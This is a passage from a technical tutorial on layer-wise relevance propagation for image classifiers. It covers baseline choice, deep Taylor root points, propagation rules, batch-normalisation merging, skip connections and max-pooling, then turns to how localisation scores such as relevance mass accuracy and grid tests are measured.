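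Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift would make many of the methods pass, but they don't regard this as a general solution. Preprocessing is unlikely to add a picture of a cat by accident, but some programs subtract the average training image pixel by pixel. This is the same kind of shift, and it can leave a faint imprint of the average image on an LRP-0 map.

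An implicit baseline of zero can hide inputs to which a network is highly sensitive. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. The network's derivatives were largest near the centre, where a tiny change in the variables x and y can send the solution to the other lobe. But x and y are close to zero there, so gradient×input gave them little relevance, and the ε-rule gave similar results. Across all test points, the signed correlation between the derivatives and the relevance assigned by methods with an implicit zero was between −0.08 and 0.02.

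Higgs and colleagues point out that the system never visits the state at zero in the original coordinates. After normalisation, zero is the average state, so relevance describes a departure from average. They consider zero a natural reference for images because near-zero pixels are often uninformative background. That holds for white digits on black, but in a normalised photograph the near-zero pixels have average brightness and may well belong to the object.

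### Root points and the zB-rule

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the baseline instead of inheriting it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function f near a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

Each term of the sum is one pixel's relevance. If f(x̃) = 0, nothing remains outside the sum, and x̃ is called a root point. For a classifier of buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The trees and sky would be identical in both images, so the difference at those pixels would be zero, and so would their relevance.

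Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. The search may fail, or the nearest root may differ from the photograph only by a tiny, meaningless perturbation. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the expansion to one neuron at a time. They treat the neuron's relevance as its output times a constant and look for an input at which that output just reaches zero.

A single neuron has many such inputs. One way to pick one is to start at the actual input and move in some direction v until the neuron's total reaches zero. Input i then receives

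R_i = Σ_j (w_ij v_i / Σ_i′ w_i′j v_i′) · R_j

where v may differ from neuron to neuron. Each direction gives a different propagation rule. Suppose a neuron subtracts a dark pixel of 0.3 from a bright one of 0.8 and has no bias, so its output and relevance are 0.5:

| Rule | Root point | Bright pixel, weight +1 | Dark pixel, weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| z+-rule | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
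| w²-rule | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| zB-rule, range 0 to 1 | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The neuron detects an edge, and every root point removes it by making the two pixels equal. LRP-0 turns both pixels black, the z+-rule darkens only the bright one, and the other two rules move both to the same grey.

The zB-rule uses the fact that pixel values have limits. Let l be the lowest possible value and h the highest. The rule moves every pixel with a positive weight towards l and every pixel with a negative weight towards h, which is the quickest way to lower the total for an image that must stay within those limits. This gives

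R_i = Σ_j (z_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij) / Σ_i′ (z_i′j − l_i′ w⁺_i′j − h_i′ w⁻_i′j) · R_j

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and w⁻ the weight if it is negative, with zero otherwise. For a positive weight, the numerator is w(x − l), so the rule measures the pixel against black. For a negative weight, it is w(x − h), so the rule measures the same pixel against white. Neither can be below zero.

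If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 has a numerator of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for a weight of +1 and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for a weight of −1. Plain background can therefore receive positive relevance whatever the sign of the weight, provided the neuron itself has positive relevance.

The grainy wall from earlier shows the effect of this choice on a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The wall is mid-grey, with pixel values alternating between 127 and 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. LRP-0 assigns the pixels alternating relevances of −127 and 128, while the zB-rule assigns every pixel exactly 0.5. The LRP-0 map looks like static and the zB map looks like a smooth tint, though both add up to the logit of 3.

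In that example, the tint is correct in total because the logit depends on the grain. Biases can produce a tint whose total is wrong. Suppose a neuron has weights of +1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and both pixels are 0.5. Its output is 1, as it would be on a uniform patch of any colour. LRP-0 gives the pixels 0.5 and −0.5 and the bias 1. The zB-rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, so it gives each pixel 0.5, and the patch gets a total relevance of 1 whatever the wall's colour. Montavon and colleagues derived the rule for networks whose biases are zero or negative, but ordinary training also produces positive ones.

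The zB-rule solves the preprocessing problem if l and h are normalised in the same way as the data. For the black pixel with a normalised weight of −0.5, the limits are −2 and 2.44, and the numerator is 1 + 1.22 = 2.22. For the raw pixel, it is 0 + 2.22, the same value. A common mistake is to set the limits to 0 and 1 when the network receives normalised images. A black pixel with a weight of +1 then has a numerator of −2 instead of 0, and the map can contain negative relevance that the rule should exclude.

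To test the rules, Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Squared derivatives put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. The zB maps were somewhat blurred but covered the whole digit and matched its position well. The w² maps were also blurred and lined up less well with the strokes.

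### Rules that ignore the pixel values

The w²-rule picks the root point nearest to the input, without any limits on the pixel values. The direction is then the weight vector itself, so each input's share depends only on its squared weight:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²) · R_j

The flat rule gives each of a neuron's n inputs the same share, R_j/n, regardless of its weight. The rule isn't derived from a root point. With weights of 3 and 1, the w²-rule divides a relevance of 1 into 0.9 and 0.1, while the flat rule gives 0.5 to each input.

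Neither rule has a pixel baseline, so shifting the input and adjusting the biases to compensate can't change their maps. But the pixel values also no longer affect how a neuron's relevance spreads within its window. A first-layer neuron in AlexNet has 363 inputs. If the corner of a cat's ear activates the neuron, the flat rule gives each input 1/363 of the neuron's relevance, including the inputs on the wall behind the ear. This produces a halo around the object.

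Samek and colleagues recommend the flat rule for showing which areas the relevant neurons cover, rather than which features inside those areas matter. The w²-rule suits inputs without natural limits. Comparing both with the zB-rule is also useful, because a pattern that appears only with the zB-rule must come from the pixel values.

### How much the theory justifies

Samek and colleagues regard deep Taylor decomposition as a strength of LRP because it replaces rules of thumb with rules derived for each type of layer. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory supports LRP much less than this suggests.

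Sixt and Landgraf's first objection concerns where the root points lie. A ReLU network has many linear regions, and its derivatives are constant within each one. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point is in the same region as the input. They prove that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region, and nothing in the standard rules keeps the root inside it. Even an all-zero root can fall outside. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −1, its output and derivative are both zero at an all-zero input, so that point lies in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

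Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for a random network with three layers of ten neurons. For every rule they tested, including LRP-0, the γ-rule and the z+-rule, some root points lay outside the correct region. Some gave the same network output as the original input, so they could not explain that output. This disproves a general guarantee that root points lie in the correct region, but we can't infer from one small untrained network how much the error distorts a trained classifier's map. Sixt and Landgraf expect the error to be worse in a trained classifier, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

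The choice of root point raises a deeper problem. If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Apart from the baseline, this is gradient×input, whose noise the theory was supposed to avoid. If the root points move with the input, the relevance also depends on how they move, because each layer differentiates the relevance of the layer above. The theory places no limit on this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any map at all.

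The practical rules avoid this freedom by treating each neuron's relevance as its output times a constant. Samek and colleagues defend this approximation by arguing that the supposed constant depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the term can be constant at best within one linear region. The z+-rule supports their caution, because its maps can become almost independent of the class even though the theory endorses the rule.

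Montavon and colleagues' formal criterion doesn't rule out maps that mark irrelevant pixels. They call a map consistent if it satisfies conservation, meaning its values add up to the network's output score, and has no negative values. They note that a map can meet this definition by spreading the score evenly over the image or by assigning all of it to the first pixel.

For a single neuron, the derivation still gives the correct baseline for a rule, such as black or white for the zB-rule. The zB- and w²-rules also conserve relevance, because each neuron's shares add up to 1 whether or not its root point is valid. But the theory can't show that a complete map is faithful.

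### Estimating the baseline from data

PatternAttribution uses the training data to choose the root point. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) divides each neuron's input into a signal, which varies with the neuron's output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. The distractor is the natural root point because it is the input without the signal.

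For a linear neuron with output y = Σ_i w_i x_i, the method uses the same ratio as PatternLocal, but without λ and with equal weight for all training images:

a_i = Cov(x_i, y) / Var(y)

The root point is then x̃_i = x_i − a_i y, and input i receives the fraction w_i a_i of the neuron's relevance. These fractions add up to 1. For neurons followed by a ReLU, a modified estimate uses the images in which the neuron is active, because the weights have to cancel the distractor only in those images.

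In the earlier two-pixel example, pixel 2 is the suppressor. A signal of 1 and noise of −2 gave pixel values of −1 and −2, and LRP-0 assigned them relevance of −1 and +2. In PatternAttribution, the pattern a is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, so the root point is (−2, −2), which is the same image without the signal. PatternAttribution therefore assigns all the relevance to pixel 1.

Another explanation for speckle is that LRP-0 treats the entire input as signal, so the distractor's contributions appear in the map even though they cancel in the network. PatternAttribution passed every shift test because shifting the input doesn't change the covariance.

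On VGG-16, estimating the directions took three to four hours on four graphics cards, after which each map needed only one backward pass. Kindermans and colleagues tested how well they could predict a neuron's output from the part of its input that each method treats as distractor. In the higher layers, a signal estimate based on the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the learned directions left much less information in the distractor. They also replaced 9 by 9 pixel patches with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and the network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution. The simpler linear estimate did poorly in this test, so the treatment of the ReLU matters a lot.

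With a baseline estimated from data, the map depends on the images used for the estimate as well as on the network. A hospital that estimates the directions from its own scans could therefore get a different map for the same network and the same patient. The method also leaves out suppressor pixels by design, so it shows where the signal is rather than which pixels the network needs.

### The usual composite

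No single rule works well throughout a convolutional network, so most LRP maps for images use a composite. Samek and colleagues describe the usual assignment, which in a network like VGG-16 runs as follows from the logit down:

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last fully connected layer | LRP-0 or ε-rule | Keeps negative contributions, which distinguish the classes |
| Other fully connected layers and sometimes the top convolutional ones | ε-rule | Keeps the signs and reduces the influence of weakly active neurons |
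| Remaining convolutional layers | γ-rule or z+-rule | Limits the large opposing contributions that build up over many layers |
| Max-pooling layers | All relevance to the largest input | Follows the path the activation took |
| First layer | zB-rule | Handles negative pixel values and has a stated baseline |

LRP-0 is suitable only near the network's output, where few layers separate the neuron from the logit and the derivatives are still fairly regular. Samek and colleagues attribute the ε-rule's advantage to its reference point, which is closer to the data than zero is. For a neuron without a bias, this point is the input multiplied by ε/(a + ε), where a is the neuron's output. With ε = 0.1, the point is halfway from zero to the input when the output is 0.1 but only 9% of the way when the output is 1, so the explanation applies mainly to weakly active neurons.

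In the convolutional layers, it is often impractical to determine whether each pixel helps or hinders the prediction. Rules that favor positive contributions assign relevance to groups of pixels instead, but some relevance leaks onto the background and some class information is lost. The γ-rule is a compromise between these rules and the noisier LRP-0, but it requires the user to choose γ.

The first layer needs a separate rule because the γ-rule assumes non-negative inputs. If a black pixel has a value of −2 after normalisation, enlarging a positive weight makes the pixel's contribution more negative, whereas the γ-rule is meant to favour positive contributions. The zB-rule avoids this problem, and the w²-rule or flat rule can replace it when the pixel limits are unknown or fine detail isn't needed.

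This assignment is a convention, and other networks may need a different one. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying the z+-rule in every hidden layer because it has no setting to tune. This is convenient for a first look, but the map should be compared with one for an unrelated class. They also report that using this one rule in every hidden layer did better than a composite of rules in a network that answers questions about images, and that the ε-rule alone worked well for a text classifier. The scores in such comparisons depend on how one measures localisation.

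One can test whether the first layer causes a background tint by switching between the zB-, w²- and flat rules while keeping the rest of the composite fixed. All three pass on the full relevance of each first-layer neuron, but only to pixels within that neuron's window. In VGG-16 the window is 3 by 3 pixels, so the total relevance of a road hundreds of pixels wide stays almost the same. If the road is red under all three rules, its relevance was already present in the first hidden layer, and the cause is in the rules for the layers above or in the network itself.

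## Batch normalisation, skip connections and equivalent networks

Two networks can compute the same logits for every image and still get different LRP maps. A background tint that remains under every first-layer rule may therefore come from how the network is built, even if the background has no effect on the logit.

Suppose a network's output is object + h₁ − h₂, where the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ both copy the same background pixel. The copies cancel, so the pixel never affects the output. When the object and the pixel both have value 1, the z+-rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only, gives half the relevance to the object and half to h₁, which passes its half to the pixel. Without h₁ and h₂, the network has the same output, but the pixel gets no relevance.

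LRP-0 gives the copies equal and opposite relevance, so the pixel's total is zero in both networks. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 equals gradient×input, and equivalent networks have the same derivatives.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, reproduced the same failure in a full-size network. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classifier, which had no connection to the other three photographs. Then they inserted a layer with two extra neurons that collect the activations from the unconnected photographs and whose outputs cancel in the next layer. The logits stayed the same, but the z+-rule now assigned nearly all the relevance to photographs that could not affect them.

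This network is contrived, but training doesn't prevent pairs of neurons from nearly cancelling. The z+ map is wrong about whether the pixel matters to the logit. It is also incomplete as a description of the network's internal steps, because it includes h₁, which carries the pixel's value, but leaves out h₂, which is just as active.

Rescaling a neuron can also change the map. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the logit unchanged, and LRP-0 and the z+-rule still give the same map. Under the ε-rule with ε = 0.1, however, a neuron with an output of 0.1 passes on half its relevance before rescaling and 91% after. Gibaru and Nyiri report a similar weakness in their Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which balances relevance over the whole network at once. In their example with a logit of 5, scaling one neuron by 9 raised the relevance passing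 through it from 3.3 to 4.3, whereas under the z+-rule it was 4 both times.

### Merging batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a common source of such differences. It keeps the values in each feature map in a similar range, which stabilises training. After training, it is a fixed function of the convolution's output x:

BN(x) = g · (x − μ)/s + b

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training (s includes a small constant for stability), and g and b are learned. Because this only scales and shifts x, one can merge it into the preceding convolution. If the convolution has weights w and bias c, the merged layer has

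w′ = (g/s) · w and c′ = (g/s) · (c − μ) + b

Rewriting a network in this way without changing its function is called canonisation.

To see what merging does to the map, suppose a convolutional neuron has contributions of 1 and −3, which add up to −2. With g = s = 1, b = 0 and μ = −3, batch normalisation adds 3, so the output is 1. If this output has a relevance of 1, the inputs can receive very different amounts:

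| Treatment of batch normalisation | Rule | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | LRP-0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Separate layer, same rule | LRP-0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Relevance passed through unchanged | LRP-0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Merged | z+-rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Separate layer, same rule | z+-rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance passed through unchanged | z+-rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |

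Passing relevance through batch normalisation unchanged reverses both signs under LRP-0, because the convolution's total is negative while the neuron's final output is positive. Under the z+-rule, the first input can get any share of the relevance, from none to all. A negative g causes a worse error. With g = −1 and μ = 0, the output is 2 and the second input raises it, but the z+-rule without merging gives all the relevance to the first.

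Some networks apply batch normalisation after the ReLU, so the next layer receives centred values. If a feature map has a mean of 2, activations of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1. With a positive weight, the weaker activation then contributes negatively. Rao and colleagues argue that centring effectively randomises the signs of contributions and moves the information about direction into the biases. Their argument applies most directly when no ReLU follows the normalisation. In the more common order, the ReLU comes last, so the next convolution receives no negative values.

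When batch normalisation comes directly before a convolution, one can merge it into that convolution instead, but zero padding complicates the merge at the image border. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 everywhere, and the convolution then pads the result with zeros and applies a 2 by 2 filter of ones. The added 1 contributes 4 to the output in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, so a single merged bias of 4 would change the network's output at the border. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and uses a bias that varies with position.

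They also merged batch normalisation into the next convolution in DenseNets, where a ReLU separates the two. They put the ReLU first and change its threshold from zero to z = μ − bs/g, the value the normalisation maps to zero. With μ = 3 and b = g = s = 1, the new ReLU raises every value below 2 to 2. The network's output is the same, but an inactive neuron now has the value 2 and can receive relevance.

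The best way to pass relevance through a normalisation layer can depend on the rule used for the other layers. Local renormalisation, an older kind of normalisation, divides each neuron's output by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared passing relevance straight through this layer with using a Taylor expansion, which also gives relevance to the neighbours that lower the output. They changed pixels to random colours, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the class score (lower is better). On ImageNet, the expansion lowered the area by 27 to 36 points compared with passing relevance straight through under the ε-rule with ε of 0.01 or 1, but raised it by 0.3 to 2 points under the αβ- and z+-rules.

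### What merging changed in experiments

Pahde and colleagues tested merging on four trained networks, with up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They used two composites, both with the ε-rule in the fully connected layers. In the convolutional layers, one used the z+-rule and the other used the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The localisation score is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the most relevant regions first and recorded how far the class score fell. Higher is better for both measures.

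| Network | Rule in convolutional layers | Localisation, unmerged → merged | Faithfulness, unmerged → merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | z+-rule | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | αβ-rule | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | z+-rule | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | αβ-rule | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | z+-rule | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | αβ-rule | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
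| DenseNet-121 | z+-rule | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | αβ-rule | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Merging moved relevance onto the object in seven of the eight cases, so some of the background relevance in the maps made without merging came from how the program treated batch normalisation. On ResNet-18, however, faithfulness stayed the same, meaning that the maps looked more sensible but were no better at identifying the pixels that mattered.

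ImageNet objects tend to be in the centre of the picture, so a map that favours the centre can score better than it should. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated the test on PASCAL VOC, where the photographs are more varied. For VGG-16, the share of relevance on the object rose from 0.36 to 0.40 with the z+-rule and from 0.38 to 0.44 with the αβ-rule. As on ImageNet, the share fell for EfficientNet-B0 with the αβ-rule, this time from 0.37 to 0.34. They conclude that this rule suits EfficientNets poorly.

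The merged maps often depended less on the class. For DenseNet-121 with the z+-rule, the similarity between the maps for the correct class and a random one rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues explain that maps concentrated on the object resemble each other more. They may be right, but rules that lose class information would have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

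They also tried merging on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects. For questions about relations between objects, the share of the objects' area covered by the most relevant pixels rose from 0.54 to 0.63. For questions about a single object, it stayed at 0.70.

In a last experiment, they divided the layers of a VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each, with and without merging, for a total of 2,592 configurations. A high γ in the lowest layers reduced noise and improved localisation and faithfulness. The γ in the fully connected layers had the strongest effect on how much the map depended on the class. For faithfulness, the best γ in the lowest layers changed considerably after merging, so a setting tuned on the unmerged network may not suit the merged one.

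### Max-pooling

Max-pooling causes a similar problem, because other layers can compute the same maximum. For non-negative inputs a and b, max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b). With a = 5 and b = 4.9, the usual rule for a pooling window gives all the relevance of 5 to a. In the equivalent ReLU network, the z+-rule gives 4.9 to b and only 0.1 to a. LRP-0 gives 5 to a and nothing to b in both networks.

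Sending all the relevance to the largest input also makes the map jump when two nearly equal inputs swap places as the largest. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the jump is proportional to the window's relevance and to the difference in how the two inputs pass relevance down to the pixels, so the map doesn't change if both pass it to the same pixels in the same proportions.

The same treatment can leave a grid in the map, because only one position in each 2 by 2 window receives relevance. Rao and colleagues saw a checkerboard in derivative-based maps of VGG-19's last convolutional layer and traced it to the pooling layer that follows. In VGG-16, a grid from the first pooling layer repeats every 2 pixels, and the spacing doubles with each further pooling layer, up to 32 pixels, so the spacing suggests which layer to examine. If pooling caused the grid, treating that layer as an average in the backward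 pass should remove it.

### Skip connections

ResNets add each block's input to the block's output, so the next layer receives h_s + h_m, where h_s comes through the skip connection and h_m through the block's convolutions. LRP has to split the relevance between the two branches. If h_s is 5 and h_m is −4, the sum is 1, and LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 5 for the skip connection and −4 for the convolutions.

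The addition in a skip connection is easy to miss in code, because it is often written as a plus sign instead of a layer. Many programs carry relevance backwards in place of derivatives, and the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1. Without a special rule for the addition, each branch receives the full relevance, so the total doubles at each addition. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with such an addition, so the total could grow by a factor of up to 65,536. Pahde and colleagues had to add a software step that made the additions visible to LRP.

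Some skip connections also reduce the resolution, using a convolution that covers a single position and moves two positions at a time in each direction. It uses only one position in four, so relevance passing through the skip branch forms a grid. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute most of the artefacts in another group's ResNet maps to this step. The grid accurately shows which positions the branch uses, but it gives no information about what the picture shows.

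Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed splitting the relevance by absolute size:

R_s = R · |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

and giving the rest to h_m. In the example, the branches get 0.56 and 0.44. This satisfies conservation and avoids large opposing values, but the second branch gets positive relevance although it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues' warning about dividing a score by absolute values applies here too.

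Otsuki and colleagues used this split with the z+-rule on ResNet-50 and passed relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. To test a map, they added pixels to an empty image, most relevant first, then removed them from the full image in the same order. Their main score is the difference between the areas under the two probability curves. On 1,000 ImageNet images, their method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for GradCAM and 0.011 for their LRP baseline. That baseline probably had unsuitable settings, because Rao and colleagues found that LRP with the z+-rule in the convolutional layers localised well on ResNet-152.

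The new split explains little of the gain over GradCAM. Dividing the relevance into equal halves gave 0.517, and sending none through the plain skip connections gave 0.510 with either kind of split. Otsuki and colleagues also rounded the relevance values to eight levels, because the unrounded maps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions. In the version that scored 0.510, rounding alone raised the score from 0.376, barely above GradCAM's. They don't report the complete method without rounding. The unrounded map is the one to examine when trying to explain background relevance in a ResNet.

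EfficientNets also need a rule for their gates, which multiply each feature map by a number between 0 and 1. Pahde and colleagues gave all the relevance to the feature map and none to the gate. But the network computes the gate from an average over the whole image, so background that affects the logit only through a gate gets no relevance.

### Hidden values of both signs

Many programs implement the z+-rule by keeping only the positive weights, which is correct after a ReLU but not when an input is negative. For an input of −2, such a program drops a weight of −1, which contributes +2, and keeps a weight of +1, which contributes −2. Rao and colleagues used a generalised γ-rule for their ResNets for this reason.

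ConvNeXt-Tiny has hidden values of both signs throughout, so the z+-rule can fail there even when the program sorts contributions correctly. If a neuron's contributions are −1 and −2, the rule has no positive contribution to assign the neuron's relevance to. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+-rule lost part of the logit on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On VGG-16, the same rule had preserved the logit to within about two parts in ten million.

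The αβ-rule has the opposite problem at neurons with only positive contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 12 and contributions of 2, 1 and 1 passes on 24, because no negative share cancels the excess. When all contributions have the same sign, Gibaru and Nyiri's version of the rule divides the relevance in proportion to them. The neuron then passes on 6, 3 and 3, and a neuron with contributions of −1 and −2 passes on one third and two thirds of its relevance. This version conserved the logit on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

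The most faithful maps on ConvNeXt-Tiny came from a variant that sets α for each neuron to its value divided by the largest value in its layer. A neuron with half the largest value passes half its relevance to its positive contributions and half to its negative ones. Both halves keep the neuron's sign, so red no longer means that a pixel counted in favour of the class. The best rule may depend on the network, since on VGG-16 this variant had a slightly lower faithfulness score than the z+-rule (0.419 against 0.431).

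### Checks before running LRP

For an unfamiliar network, it saves time to check the construction before comparing rules, in this order:

1. List every operation between the pixels and the logit, including additions and multiplications that the code doesn't define as layers. Each needs a rule.
2. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored means. Otherwise the map for one image depends on the other images in the batch.
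3. Merge batch normalisation and compare the logits before and after on several images. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the merged network is not the same function, and padding is a likely cause.
4. Record the smallest input to each layer. If some are negative, make sure the program sorts contributions by their own sign and not by the sign of the weight, and look for neurons without any positive contribution.
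5. Run LRP-0 and add up the relevance after each block, including the biases. A total that doubles points to a skip connection.
6. If the network has only ReLU and max-pooling layers besides its linear ones, check that the LRP-0 map equals gradient×input both before and after merging.
7. Run the intended composite with and without merging, and with pooling treated both ways. If the relevance on the road appears in only one of these maps, the treatment of that layer is the likely cause. If it appears in all of them, the rule itself may still be responsible, as in the network with h₁ and h₂, so the next step is to replace the road and compute the logit again.

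## Measuring how well a map localises

Even for a correctly prepared network, different rules give different maps of the same image. Researchers often compare these maps by a localisation score, which is the share of a map's relevance that lies inside a marked region, usually a box around the object or a mask that follows its outline. A high score can come from a good map, but also from a large object or from how the score counts negative relevance.

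### One map, several scores

Suppose a map has relevance of +6 and −2 inside the mask and +4 and −3 outside it. The share inside depends on which values one counts:

| Values counted | Inside | Whole map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive values only | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Absolute values | 8 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Net values | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The net score is highest because the values outside the mask largely cancel, but it is also the least stable. If the −3 were −5, the map would add up to 3 and the score would be 4/3, or 1.33. In LRP-0 maps of VGG-16, the positive and negative values nearly cancel over the whole image, so the denominator can be close to zero and the net score can take almost any value.

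The positive and absolute scores always lie between 0 and 1, but speckle lowers them. Adding +10 and −10 on each side of the mask's edge reduces the positive score to 16/30 = 0.53 and the absolute score to 28/55 = 0.51. The net score stays at 0.80 because each region's total is unchanged. A low positive or absolute score may therefore reflect pixel-to-pixel noise rather than misplaced evidence.

The absolute score also rises with negative relevance on the object. Changing the −2 inside the mask to −20 would raise the score from 0.53 to 0.79, although the object would then count heavily against the class. The positive score would stay at 0.60.

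In the code, Rao and colleagues add up the three colour channels before they select the positive values. In the opposite order, a pixel with 0.6 in red and −0.5 in green would count as 0.6 instead of 0.1. They also give a score of 0 to any map without positive relevance, because the ratio is then undefined. This happens, for example, when the z+-rule is used to explain a class with a negative logit. Such zeros can lower a dataset's average even though they don't measure where the relevance lies.

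The share of total relevance that falls inside the mask is often called relevance mass accuracy. Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels by relevance. If the mask contains K pixels, it is the share of the image's K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask. The pointing game uses only the most relevant pixel in each image. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies on the object, and the score is the share of hits over a dataset.

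These measures can give very different results for the same map. Suppose an object covers 100 of an image's 400 pixels. Each object pixel has a relevance of 5, one stray background pixel has 50, and the other 299 background pixels have 1. The mass accuracy is 500/849 = 0.59. The rank accuracy is 0.99, since the top 100 pixels are the stray one and 99 from the object. The result in the pointing game is a miss, because the pixel with the highest relevance is outside the object.

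Rank accuracy is a poor choice for detecting a smooth background tint. If the tint rose from 1 to 4.9 per pixel, almost as strong as the object, the mass accuracy would fall to 0.25 but the rank accuracy would stay at 0.99.

### The chance level

A map that spreads its relevance evenly over the image has a mass accuracy equal to the object's share of the area. Picking pixels at random gives the same expected value for rank accuracy and the pointing game. A score of 0.60 is therefore six times the chance level for an object that covers 10% of the image and hardly better than chance for one that covers 58%.

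A simple correction is to rescale the score s by the object's share of the area, a:

(s − a) / (1 − a)

This value is 0 for a map that spreads its relevance evenly and 1 for a map with all its relevance on the object. In the two cases above, the score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

Without such a correction, scores from different datasets are not comparable. Pahde and colleagues' scores for VGG-16 were much lower on PASCAL VOC than on ImageNet, and smaller objects in PASCAL VOC could account for much of that gap. The chance level also varies with object size within a dataset, so it helps to average the scores for small and large objects separately.

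The object's area is too low a baseline when objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. A map that puts 60% of its relevance on the central quarter of every image scores 0.60 on centred objects that fill that quarter, whatever the network does. To measure this effect, pair each mask with the map of a different image. If the mismatched pairs score 0.55 and the correct pairs 0.60, the maps contain little information about where each object is.

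Boxes raise the chance level further, because they include background. If an animal fills 60% of its box, relevance on the other 40% counts as correct. A rule that produces a halo of relevance around the object can therefore score well against boxes but badly against masks.

None of these corrections helps if the network uses the road or sky around the object, because a faithful map then gets a low score.

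### Grids of four photographs

Grid tests use whole photographs rather than objects as the target regions. Rao and colleagues put four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, ran the network on the grid as one image, and made a map for each of the four classes. The score is the share of positive relevance that lies in the photograph of the explained class. The chance score is 0.25 regardless of the objects' size. When the explained class is "cat", relevance on the road under the cat counts as correct because the road is in the cat's photograph. A map that favours the centre of the grid gains no advantage, since the four photographs meet there.

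The test used ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so each contained strong evidence for its own class and probably little for the others. Each method produced 2,000 maps from 500 grids. The test focused on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and five other convolutional networks gave similar results.

In the pixel maps of gradient×input, positive relevance was almost as likely to lie in the wrong photographs as in the right one. LRP did best of all the methods tested. The main LRP composite used the ε-rule with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, the z+-rule in the convolutional layers and the zB-rule in the first layer.

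Some methods localise better than others partly because they explain less of the network. GradCAM usually covers only the layers above the last convolution, which is much easier than tracing a logit back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore compared the methods at the same layers. Gradient×input localised about as well as GradCAM at the last convolutional layer, but became steadily worse closer to the pixels. GradCAM did well only near the end of the network, while LRP did well throughout.

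For gradient×input, the relevance is in the correct photograph at the last convolutional layer and scatters as it propagates down to the input. The same comparison helps diagnose a single composite. If one stops the map at several layers and computes the score at each, a sudden drop shows which layers to examine.

An average score can hide rare but serious failures. Rao and colleagues sorted the maps by score and averaged the maps within each score range, with separate ranges for the best 2% and the worst 2%. Every method, including LRP, did poorly on some grids.

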